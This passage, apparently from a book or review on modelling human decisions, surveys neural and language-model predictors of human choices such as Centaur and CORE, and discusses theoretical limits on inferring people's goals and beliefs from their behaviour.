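In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues made an early attempt to get this kind of learning from a network. They trained the network on simulated agents in small grid worlds, not on people. In one experiment, each grid was 11 by 11 squares and held some walls and four coloured objects. Each agent had its own fixed preferences among the objects, received a small penalty for every step, and planned perfectly.

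The network had three parts. The first turned an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers describing its character. The second summarised the current episode and was added for agents whose behaviour depended on what they had seen so far. The third combined these summaries with the current position to predict the agent's next move, the object it would eventually take, and the squares it would visit. The training data came from many agents, so the network had to learn to assess a new agent quickly. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

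After watching one episode, the network could predict a new agent's behaviour in a new grid. When the researchers gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for moving, it also learned how much a choice reveals about an agent's preferences. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant orange object, the network predicted that it would choose orange again from anywhere in the next grid. If the agent had just taken the nearest object, the network mostly predicted that it would do so again. An inverse planner would draw the same distinction, but the researchers had not given the network a reward function or a planner. When they limited the character summary to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar summaries.

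Another experiment concerned false beliefs. The agents could see only the 5 × 5 squares around them. They had to visit a marked square before fetching their favourite object, and when they stepped on it there was a 10% chance that the objects would swap places. An agent that couldn't see the swap kept heading for the old location. This is a grid version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child watches somebody move Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, then has to say where Sally will look for it. The network, which saw the whole grid, learned to predict that agents would act on what they had seen, even when the objects had since moved.

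This shows that a pattern-based model can learn regularities that people would describe in terms of goals and beliefs. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers had built or trained the agents to have goals, and the training episodes included swaps that agents couldn't see. In a simpler experiment, the network was worse at predicting agents from a population it hadn't been trained on. People's goals are less tidy, and researchers can't generate unlimited episodes of human behaviour.

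### Order in choices that looked random

In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied networks to data from real people playing a simple game called the horizon task. A player chooses between two slot machines that pay different amounts on average. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and the player then has either one free choice or six. With six, trying the machine she knows less about can be worthwhile, because she can use what she learns in later plays. The pooled data covered 1,392 people and 169,376 games.

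The standard model of the first free choice is a small agent model with noisy rationality:

P(machine a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + B) / η))

Here ΔR is the difference in average payout so far, αΔI is a bonus for the less familiar machine, B is a preference for one side of the screen, and η is decision noise, which corresponds to 1/β. Anything the first three terms don't explain goes into η, so the model treats it as random.

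Luo and colleagues trained seven kinds of network on the same choices and compared them by McFadden's pseudo-R², the fraction by which a model reduces the loss from constant guessing. The standard model scored 0.217, and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. The standard model typically gave the actual choice a probability of 0.58, and the best network gave it 0.65. Some of the variation left as noise in the standard model was therefore predictable.

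Much of that structure seems to lie in differences between individuals. These networks were given each player's identity and data from her other games. Networks without this information correctly predicted the player's choice of machine 81.1% of the time in short games and 73.1% in long ones, about the same as the standard model's 80.7% and 73.2%. Networks with it reached 81.9% and 75.9%. When the researchers used only each person's first game, the networks did worse than the standard model, but that test involved only about 140 games, and a formula with three adjustable numbers is hard to beat with so little data.

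The networks also failed to remove the main effect that the standard model attributes to noise. Choices remained about six percentage points less predictable in long games than in short ones, and neither other architectures nor additional history closed the gap. Luo and colleagues conclude that people probably do explore partly at random, but they note that boredom, attention or eye movements, which the data did not record, might explain some of the remaining variation. Later sections discuss similar work on choices between gambles, and networks used to steer people's choices.

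### Centaur, one model for 160 experiments

Each of these networks learned one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues aimed to predict behaviour in any psychological experiment that can be described in words. They built a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each participant's session as a plain-English transcript that included the instructions, what the participant saw and chose, and what happened.

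They then built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on the transcripts. The loss counted only the participants' responses, so the training rewarded the model for predicting people and not for completing instructions. Training left the original parameters fixed and adjusted a set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. It took about five days on a single processor.

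Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The average loss was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training, and 0.56 for a set of established psychological models, each designed for its own kind of task. Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the psychological models, and beat them in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each psychological model used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately.

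Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. One was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships. In the spaceship version, which was in Psych-101, a player picks one of two ships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and looks for treasure where it lands. Suppose a ship makes a rare trip to the other planet and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will choose the same ship again, while one who plans will choose the ship that usually goes to that planet. On the magic carpet version, Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the psychological model and 0.63 for Llama. In a game with three slot machines instead of two, Centaur's loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the psychological model and 0.62 for Llama. Guessing at random among three machines gives 1.10, so the psychological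 model, which had been fitted to the two-machine game, was of little use here. Centaur also beat Llama on logical reasoning problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, with a loss of 1.65 compared with 1.92.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a model that people can understand. In an experiment where people chose between two products using expert ratings, the researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers changed the rule to weigh both the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability, it fitted the data as well as Centaur. Researchers can use a pattern-based model in this way to estimate how much a simpler model leaves unexplained.

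### Good forecasts, poor simulations

A model can predict each next choice well without being able to behave like a person for a whole session. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a task in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds reverse halfway through. Most people notice and switch. If a player switches once in 100 trials, a model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the model plays the game itself, it will repeat its first choice more or less indefinitely, whatever the rewards. Its predictions were accurate only because each one was based on the player's actual previous choice.

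Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on three tasks, both at predicting choices and at playing by itself. On the reversal task, it predicted choices better than Llama, but when it played by itself it adapted less after the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it predicted in this task came from a simple learning model rather than a person, which weakens the evidence somewhat. On the horizon task, which used human data, Centaur predicted choices about as well as a psychological model, but its own games did not show the difference between long and short horizons that the task was designed to measure. The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Players have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur did worse than a specialised model at both prediction and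 simulation, and it stuck to old rules much more than people do.

The horizon result is hard to reconcile with the simulations that Binz and colleagues ran for the original paper. In those, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points on the horizon task, compared with 52.8 for people, and showed a similar tendency to seek information. On the two-step task, its simulated players included planners, non-planners and mixtures of the two, as human players do. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Namazova and colleagues looked at choices trial by trial, and a simulated player can earn a human-like total without improving over the game as people do. Their test is more relevant to somebody who wants to try out a new experiment or policy on simulated people, because the model then has no earlier human choices to base its predictions on.

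### Did Centaur learn a shortcut?

Critics also argue that Centaur may predict well for the wrong reasons. People's responses contain regularities that have little to do with the task, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed information about the task. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the participant's choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J.

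Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks without instructions or with the false ones, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not really understand instructions. The false-instruction test is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript showed her choosing other letters despite the order. A human forecaster who read it would also stop expecting J. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text on every task, so it was using some of that text's information. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, made a similar point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but thought the test had shifted the burden of proof to Centaur's defenders.

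The broadest test so far supports the defenders on this point. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur and removed information in stages from the transcripts of 27 experiments. They measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained, on a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means no better than chance.

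| What the transcript still contained | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The layout and choices, with vague words in place of what people saw and the results | −0.12 |
| The choices, with minimal instructions | −0.26 |

The models therefore didn't need most of the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but they did need what the participants saw and the feedback they got. Past choices alone were not enough on average, although they were enough on some of the tasks that Xie and Zhu had used. However, a model that only lacked information could guess and score 0. The negative scores mean that the models made confident wrong forecasts, so the odd-looking transcripts probably also made the forecasts worse.

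Oh and Gobet found that model size hardly mattered for familiar experiments. When the extra training adjusted enough parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. High accuracy on familiar experiments was a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the larger models were clearly better, but only three of the 14 retrained models beat the best model without the extra training.

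Centaur's creators have not replied to these criticisms point by point, and they did not answer Live Science's questions. The closest they have come is a test in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), by Binz, Akata and colleagues. They built a larger collection, Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people, and tested Centaur on the tasks that were new to it. Training on Psych-101 had improved its predictions on those tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), by outside researchers Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, also found transfer, using nine published studies in which programmers answered questions about code. Centaur matched the programmers' answers better than Llama did, and it relied less on their earlier responses, which is the opposite of what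 the shortcut explanation would suggest.

Even fairly successful prediction would not settle what we can learn about the mind from Centaur. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the two-step task but no training on it. Some matched human behaviour nearly as well as Centaur did, so Centaur's fit is weak evidence of human-like mechanisms. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of cognition has to rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could presumably learn to predict this if the data showed it. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that because the model lacks basic human limits, it behaves in wildly implausible ways when experimenters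 change a task slightly or give absurd instructions.

Someone who only wants forecasts of familiar tasks can ignore most of this. But human limits, such as forgetting, carry over to new situations, and a model without those limits built in has to learn their effects from examples.

### A small model made of memory

In October 2026, two of Centaur's creators published a model that does have some mechanisms built in. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, call it CORE, for contextual retrieval and encoding. It reads the same kind of transcript, converted into speech sounds, and passes it through six layers of memory. Each layer stores associations, lets them fade, and retrieves those that resemble the current situation. It stores only what it failed to predict. For a single number, the rule would be

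new memory = α · old memory + β · (input − α · old memory)

where α controls forgetting and β is a learning rate (not the β of noisy rationality). With no forgetting (α = 1) and β = 0.5, a memory that a slot machine pays 40 points becomes 50 after a payout of 60. In CORE the memories are tables of numbers, and α and β themselves depend on the context.

Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201 in which people responded by pressing buttons. CORE has 452,608 parameters, roughly 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. On about 600,000 choices from held-out sessions, its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.65 for Centaur, and it predicted people's choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies.

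However, the two models learned from different data. CORE was trained on other sessions of all 137 experiments. Centaur had been trained only on Psych-101, the smaller collection, and Binz and Schulz report no retraining on the rest. They also used newly written transcripts, whose format may not have suited Centaur. A small Transformer, the standard type of network behind language models, is a better comparison because they trained it on the same sessions as CORE. Its loss was 0.55, and CORE beat it in all 62 studies. The Transformer also beat Centaur overall, despite having no psychological theory built in, so training data may explain much of CORE's lead over Centaur.

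CORE could also simulate whole sessions. Binz and Schulz ran it through 47 experiments and checked for 67 effects that the original studies had reported and the human data confirmed. It reproduced 50 of them, including all 11 on exploration and 10 of 11 on learning from reward. It did worst on language and social judgement, with 7 of 12, probably because it has no information beyond the transcripts. A version with only one layer of memory reproduced 22 effects.

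CORE is a process model, though a loose one, since training determines what it stores and when. Its success doesn't count as evidence for agent models, because it has no reward function or planner. It has to learn from the transcripts even that people tend to return to options that rewarded them well. It reproduced only four of six effects in planning tasks, and in one two-step experiment its simulated players did not show the planning that people had. Binz and Schulz attribute this to the lack of a planning mechanism, and an agent model might help with the missing effects. The results support memory and error-driven learning as good building blocks for predicting behaviour in the laboratory, where most sessions last less than an hour.

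### Chatbots as stand-ins for people

The quickest way to get a pattern-based model of people is to ask a general language model to role-play a person. The user describes the person and a situation, then either reads off the probability the model assigns to each answer or collects many answers and counts them. Researchers already use these simulated people in place of human participants. Some studies have found close agreement with real results and others have found large differences, which is partly why Binz and colleagues built Psych-201.

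They used it to compare "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to be useful assistants. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better. Training to follow instructions made predictions worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training to reason made them worse by 0.14. These are small effects, but in the Qwen family of models, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even though the base models kept improving. Most earlier studies had used the assistant versions, which are easier to get and to prompt.

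One likely reason is that developers reward assistants for correct answers, and people often give wrong ones. Suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but the answer is 5p. A model that has learned to get such puzzles right may put too much probability on 5p when asked to predict someone's answer. Binz and colleagues found some of the largest losses in reasoning tasks, and they cite earlier work in which older language models showed human-like biases and newer ones behaved more rationally. An agent model with β set too high makes much the same mistake. An assistant that plans around its users could therefore overestimate how sensibly they will act, even though nobody programmed it to assume they are rational.

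Researchers also commonly give the model a persona, such as a 35-year-old German woman with a university degree. Earlier studies found that this can bring a model's answers closer to those of a population. To test whether personas also help predict individuals, Binz and colleagues included each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The two findings are compatible. If 60% of a group would answer yes, a model that gives every member a 60% chance of answering yes gets the group exactly right but cannot tell any two members apart.

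The test may understate how much a persona helps when no other information is available, because the transcripts also contained the participant's own earlier choices. In the horizon task, records of a player's other games did improve the forecasts. A person's past behaviour in the same kind of situation probably predicts her next choice better than her age or nationality does.

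## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

A person's past choices are good evidence about her next one but much poorer evidence about her reasons for making them. Those reasons start to matter when a forecaster has to predict what she will do after something changes. Some of this difficulty would remain no matter how long anyone watched her.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation that can arise, so further observation would teach him nothing. His task is to split her policy, π, into a planner and a reward function. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. They prove this with a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

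Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what a person prefers. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between preferences and rationality remains because the observer doesn't independently know how rational the person is.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the walker at the fork always turns left, towards the café. The ordinary explanation is that she wants to reach the café and takes the shorter way. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three stranger explanations, "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function, that fit just as well. In the first, she wants nothing. Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner returns "left at this fork" for any reward function. In the second, turning left here is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0, and a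 greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. She is perfectly rational and turns left for its own sake. The third is the negation of the second, so turning left is worth −1 and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The opposite of the ordinary explanation is also possible. She may want to avoid the café but plan so badly that she always chooses the route that is worst for her, and no record of her walks could rule this out.

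### Whether simplicity helps

Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out these contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns the simplest pair that fits the policy into the policy itself, so the policy can be hardly any more complex than that pair. Another short instruction, such as "return this policy whatever the reward" or "give a reward of 1 for whatever this policy does", turns the policy into a degenerate pair. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair. Negating a pair adds only two minus signs, so the explanation in which the walker hates the café is about as simple as the one in which the walker likes it.

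The length of "a few instructions" depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes millions of lines. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but the designer can make that amount as large as they like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which these operations are short, and concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The restriction is fairly easy to accept, since a language that needed thousands of lines for a minus sign would be useless.

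A more serious weakness is that "about as simple" need not mean "about as probable". When lengths are turned into probabilities, each additional bit usually halves the probability, so a sensible pair ten bits shorter than its rivals would be about 1,000 times as likely. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be much longer than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture. Their main argument is that the sensible pair would have to contain a lot of detail about bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their own minds.

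This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program for a person's policy might use something like wants and biases, much as the shortest way to list the positions of the planets is probably to calculate them from the law of gravity. If so, the sensible pair would be simpler than the three degenerate ones. But it would still differ from its negation by only two minus signs, and more data would not widen that gap, because both pairs fit everything the person does.

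Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. A penalty for slow programs doesn't remove the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but it doesn't rule out using one of them in half of the situations and another in the rest.

### Where the explanations part company

All five explanations predict that the walker will turn left at this fork. Anyone who only wants to forecast that turn needs only the policy. The table shows what each planner and reward together predict when an observer applies them to two new situations. In one, the café and the bookshop have swapped premises and she knows it. In the other, somebody offers her £10 to turn right. The observer adds the £10 to the reward for that turn and assumes it outweighs the longer walk.

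| What she wants, and how she plans | Shops swap | £10 for turning right |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the café; takes the best route | Right | Right |
| Nothing; always gives the recorded answer | Left | Left |
| To turn left; takes the best action | Left | Right |
| Not to turn left; takes the worst action | Left | Left |
| To avoid the café; takes the worst route | Right | Left |

The last explanation gets the swap right because its errors about the planner and the reward cancel out. They stop cancelling when somebody changes only the planner or only the reward, as the observer does by adding the £10. The same would happen if a machine competently pursued the inferred reward on her behalf, since it would keep her out of the café for good. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the resulting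 loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

The observer could try both changes. If she turns right both times, only the first explanation in the table fits. But her responses are now part of her policy, and the same method produces new degenerate pairs for the larger policy, such as a planner that always answers "left, unless the shops have swapped or someone is paying". To reject this planner, the observer has to assume that she plans the same way in each situation rather than following a list of special cases. Most people would readily accept this assumption, but it does not come from observing her.

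### A known planner, an unknown goal

Even if the observer assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, observed behaviour does not determine the reward function. Economists have long studied this case as dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the results in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

In the earlier example, the wrong turn made the trip 2 units longer, so a walker bound for the café turned left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.13 and −2.13. A second walker might not care about either shop, but find turning left slightly unpleasant (a reward of −0.13) and turning right much more so (−2.13). The difference is again 2, so she would also turn left 88% of the time. Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of any policy is a reward function that fits the policy perfectly.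 If the shops swapped premises, the first walker would turn right 88% of the time, while the second would still turn left 88% of the time.

More generally, an analyst can pick any function h of the state and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over where action a may lead, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. What the person gains on entering a state she gives back on leaving it, so her policy stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the result in full: with the planner and the environment known, behaviour fixes the reward up to a term of this kind and no further. But r′ is calculated for the old map. If a road now leads somewhere else, the added terms no longer cancel, and r and r′ predict different behaviour.

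As with the procrastinating student, a good fit doesn't show that the assumed model of how the person plans is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is noisily rational for some reward function, which may not be the person's own.

Economists usually work around the problem by fixing the value of one action in every state. In work on serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers set the value of giving up on a story to zero and measured all other values relative to it. If such an assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the data perfectly, but its predictions for new conditions may be wrong. Another solution is to observe the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, which determines the reward up to a constant.

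Some predictions don't need either remedy. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that a model can give a definite prediction about a particular change even when the data don't determine the reward. For example, if someone pays the walker 1 unit to turn right, the gap between the two turns shrinks from 2 to 1. The probability of turning left then falls to 0.73, whether she likes the café or dislikes right turns. An analyst can therefore check whether the reward functions that fit the data give different predictions for the change being studied, and needs a remedy only if they do.

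### A known goal, unknown beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the agent's goal but not all of its beliefs. The agent always takes the action it expects to be best, and it has correct beliefs about what each action does in the setting where it is observed. An intervention can still make its behaviour impossible to predict, because different beliefs about how the world works can fit everything the observer has seen.

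In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. Patients fall into five equally common types, and blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1.

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Nobody can see a patient's type, so the records show only that treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. A system whose goal is patient recovery will choose B on average.

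Now the hospital gives everyone a second drug, which sets blood pressure to 1. This changes nothing for types 1 and 4, so A still cures one of the two and B cures both. But nobody has seen the other three types with a blood pressure of 1. In one possible model of the world, none of those three would recover with A and two would recover with B, so A would work for 20% of all patients and B for 80%. In another, all three would recover with A and none with B, so A would work for 80% and B for 40%. Both models match the records exactly. A system that believes the first model will choose B and one that believes the second will choose A, but a system's past behaviour doesn't show which model it believes.

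The records narrow B's overall lead to between −40 and +80 percentage points. Types 1 and 4 give B a lead of 20 points, and the other three types, who make up 60% of patients, could add up to 60 points to that lead or take up to 60 away. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its options. The observer can rule out an option if some alternative would still be better even if every unseen case went as badly as possible for the alternative and as well as possible for the option. Here, B's lead among patients already at level 1 would have to exceed the share of patients not at level 1. If only 10% of patients were at level 0 and the lead were still 20 points, the observer could be sure of B. Behaviour in a new situation is thus easier to predict the more often that situation came up by itself in the old data.

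The condition is exact because, whenever it fails, one can construct two models that both fit the records but lead to opposite choices. Observing the agent in several settings tightens the limits. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, no amount of earlier behaviour rules anything out.

Bellot and colleagues had AI agents in mind, but the same problem arises with people. Two drivers who both want to avoid a collision might both yield to fast cars at a merge, but for different reasons. One thinks that people who drive fast are pushy and won't give way, and the other thinks that fast cars need longer to stop. Suppose the motorway operator then brings in a device that sets every car's speed. A high speed would no longer be evidence that the person at the wheel is pushy, so the first driver would have less reason to yield, while the second would have as much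 reason as before.

In some respects people must be harder to predict than the agents in the theorem, since they have mistaken beliefs, don't always choose what they think best, and have goals that nobody has written down. Bellot and colleagues show how relaxing such assumptions weakens the limits. In the original example, B's lead could be no worse than −40 points, and A's no worse than −80. If the system's beliefs can differ slightly from the true frequencies (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance), the limits are −55 and −88. If the system pursues its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that it counts at least 90% of recoveries as healthy, the limits are −64 and −82. With no known link between the two ideas of health, both limits are −100, so the records don't help to predict either lead.

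People are easier in another respect, because an observer usually has a fair idea of what they believe, whereas the limits allow for every model of the world that fits the records, however odd. The forecast that the walker would take the lane when workmen closed the street assumed that she knew how long the lane was, as anyone who lives nearby probably does. The observer has good reason to assume this, but that reason did not come from watching her turn left.

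### Learning how people plan

People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A machine would need some of these assumptions too. The hope is that a few will be enough and that data can supply the rest.

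In some tasks, it is useful to assume that the goal is known. A professional tennis player, for example, presumably serves to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) calculated the best strategy for choosing where to serve and found that most elite servers could win significantly more often by following it. If they are serving to win, this gap has to come from mistaken beliefs or poor choices. Without that assumption, a preference for serving at the receiver's body could explain their behaviour equally well.

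Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn how simulated agents plan from tasks with known goals, then use this to infer unknown goals. The agents acted in small grid worlds. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation as described earlier. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve types in all. The researchers trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then had it infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. They scored it by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

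The learned planner scored 90% on average. The same network scored 67% when trained to assume perfect rationality and 80% when trained to assume noisy rationality. A version without known rewards, which started from a rational planner and then adjusted planner and reward together, scored 86%. Learning people's biases therefore looks possible in principle, if people plan the same way across tasks.

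Shah and colleagues were nevertheless discouraged, because the network planned poorly. On the rational agent, an exact calculation scored 98% and the learned planner about 87%, a larger loss than the typical gain from learning the bias. The comparison somewhat favours the exact calculation, which assumed an agent without noise and scored only 9% on the noisy version of the same agent. Real people are noisy as well as biased, but the study tested only simulated agents.

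Their most telling result comes from a version with neither known rewards nor a rational starting point. The rewards it inferred were practically useless, scoring 3%. But when the researchers moved the walls and had each version predict the agents' next moves, this version was the most accurate for all twelve agents. For the rational agent it was right 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the version that had learned from known rewards. Its planner and reward were useless separately but predicted behaviour well together, like those of the walker who hates the café and plans terribly.

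Biases can help an observer who knows about them infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole wherever the larger prize is, so an observer can't tell from her choice which prize she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she wants, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference.

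### Looking inside, and asking

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help distinguish between explanations that fit her actions equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only four tens could beat, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if a variable called "cards" actually represents the cards, and for a human Alice, someone would have to find the equivalent in her brain.

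Asking Alice what she wants is easier, and speech can also cover situations that have never come up, such as what the walker would do if the street were closed. But talking is behaviour too, so a complete policy already includes everything Alice would say, and the theorem applies to it. To treat her answer as evidence of what she wants, an observer has to make another normative assumption, that people mostly know what they want and mostly tell the truth. This assumption is reasonable within limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's answers about their values, and in which people failed to notice their own biases.

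### What a pattern-based model also needs

A pattern-based model does not split a person's policy into goals and planning, so it does not need normative assumptions. Tasks with known goals are not especially useful for it, and it can treat what people say as another input. If 70% of students who say they will revise tonight do so, the model can learn that rate without determining whether the others were lying or weak-willed.

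A pattern-based model needs help predicting the effects of interventions, at least as much as an agent model does. In the hospital example, the observer could narrow the range only by assuming that the system wanted patients to recover. A pattern-based model doesn't assume goals, so it has no basis for predicting the better treatment, even when one is clearly better, unless it has learned to do so from other cases. It needs records from places where somebody made a similar change, or an assumption about which causes of behaviour will stay the same.

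## Accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar choices

Researchers have compared agent models and pattern-based models most closely on choices between gambles. A few numbers describe a gamble completely, thousands of people can make such choices online, and theorists have been proposing formulas to predict them for almost 300 years.

### Two theories of a gamble

Suppose a gamble pays $10 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. It pays $5 on average, but many people would sell it for less. A person's certainty equivalent for the gamble is the sure amount she considers exactly as good. Say that one person's is $3.

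Under expected utility theory, if a gamble pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, her certainty equivalent y satisfies

u(y) = p·u(z₁) + (1 − p)·u(z₂)

where u is again the value of an outcome. A common choice for money is u(z) = zᵃ, with a below 1 if each extra dollar matters less than the one before. With a = 0.58, $10 has a value of 3.80. Half of that is 1.90, which is about the value of $3.

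Prospect theory adds the distortion of probabilities described earlier, written here as w:

v(y) = w(p)·v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))·v(z₂)

w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

Here v replaces u and can follow a different curve for losses than for gains. A low δ makes her pessimistic about winning z₁, and a γ below 1 makes her overrate small chances relative to large ones. If she takes money at face value, so that v(z) = z, then δ = 0.43 gives w(1/2) = 0.30 and again a certainty equivalent of $3.

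The two explanations make different predictions about other gambles. For a 1/10 chance of $20 and otherwise $10, expected utility with a = 0.58 predicts a certainty equivalent of $10.87, while prospect theory predicts $10.46 if γ = 1 and $11.25 if γ = 0.5. An analyst can't use her answer to the even gamble to choose between these values of γ, because γ cancels out of the formula when p is 1/2. Estimating γ therefore requires her answers to gambles with other odds.

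To predict a choice between two gambles, analysts usually calculate a value for each and then assume noisy rationality.

### Two prediction contests

Some of the known departures from rational choice contradict each other. For example, people give rare events too much weight in one-off decisions based on a description, and too little when they rely on past experience. In 2015 researchers held an open contest to predict such choices, described in *From anomalies to forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2017). According to the contest's web page (Hebrew University, *From Anomalies to Forecasts*), the organisers first looked for 14 of these departures in their own experiment and found all of them, though usually weaker than in the original studies. Entrants received the results for 90 choice problems, 60 of them picked at random, and had to predict the results for 60 more.

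Fifty-three teams registered and 25 submitted a model. The winners, Cohen and Cohen, entered a variant of BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model the organisers had published as a baseline. BEAST is a process model that combines each gamble's average payoff with the results of several kinds of simulated draws, to imitate a person imagining how the gambles might turn out. Variants of BEAST took the first 13 places, ahead of models that included generalisations of expected utility and prospect theory.

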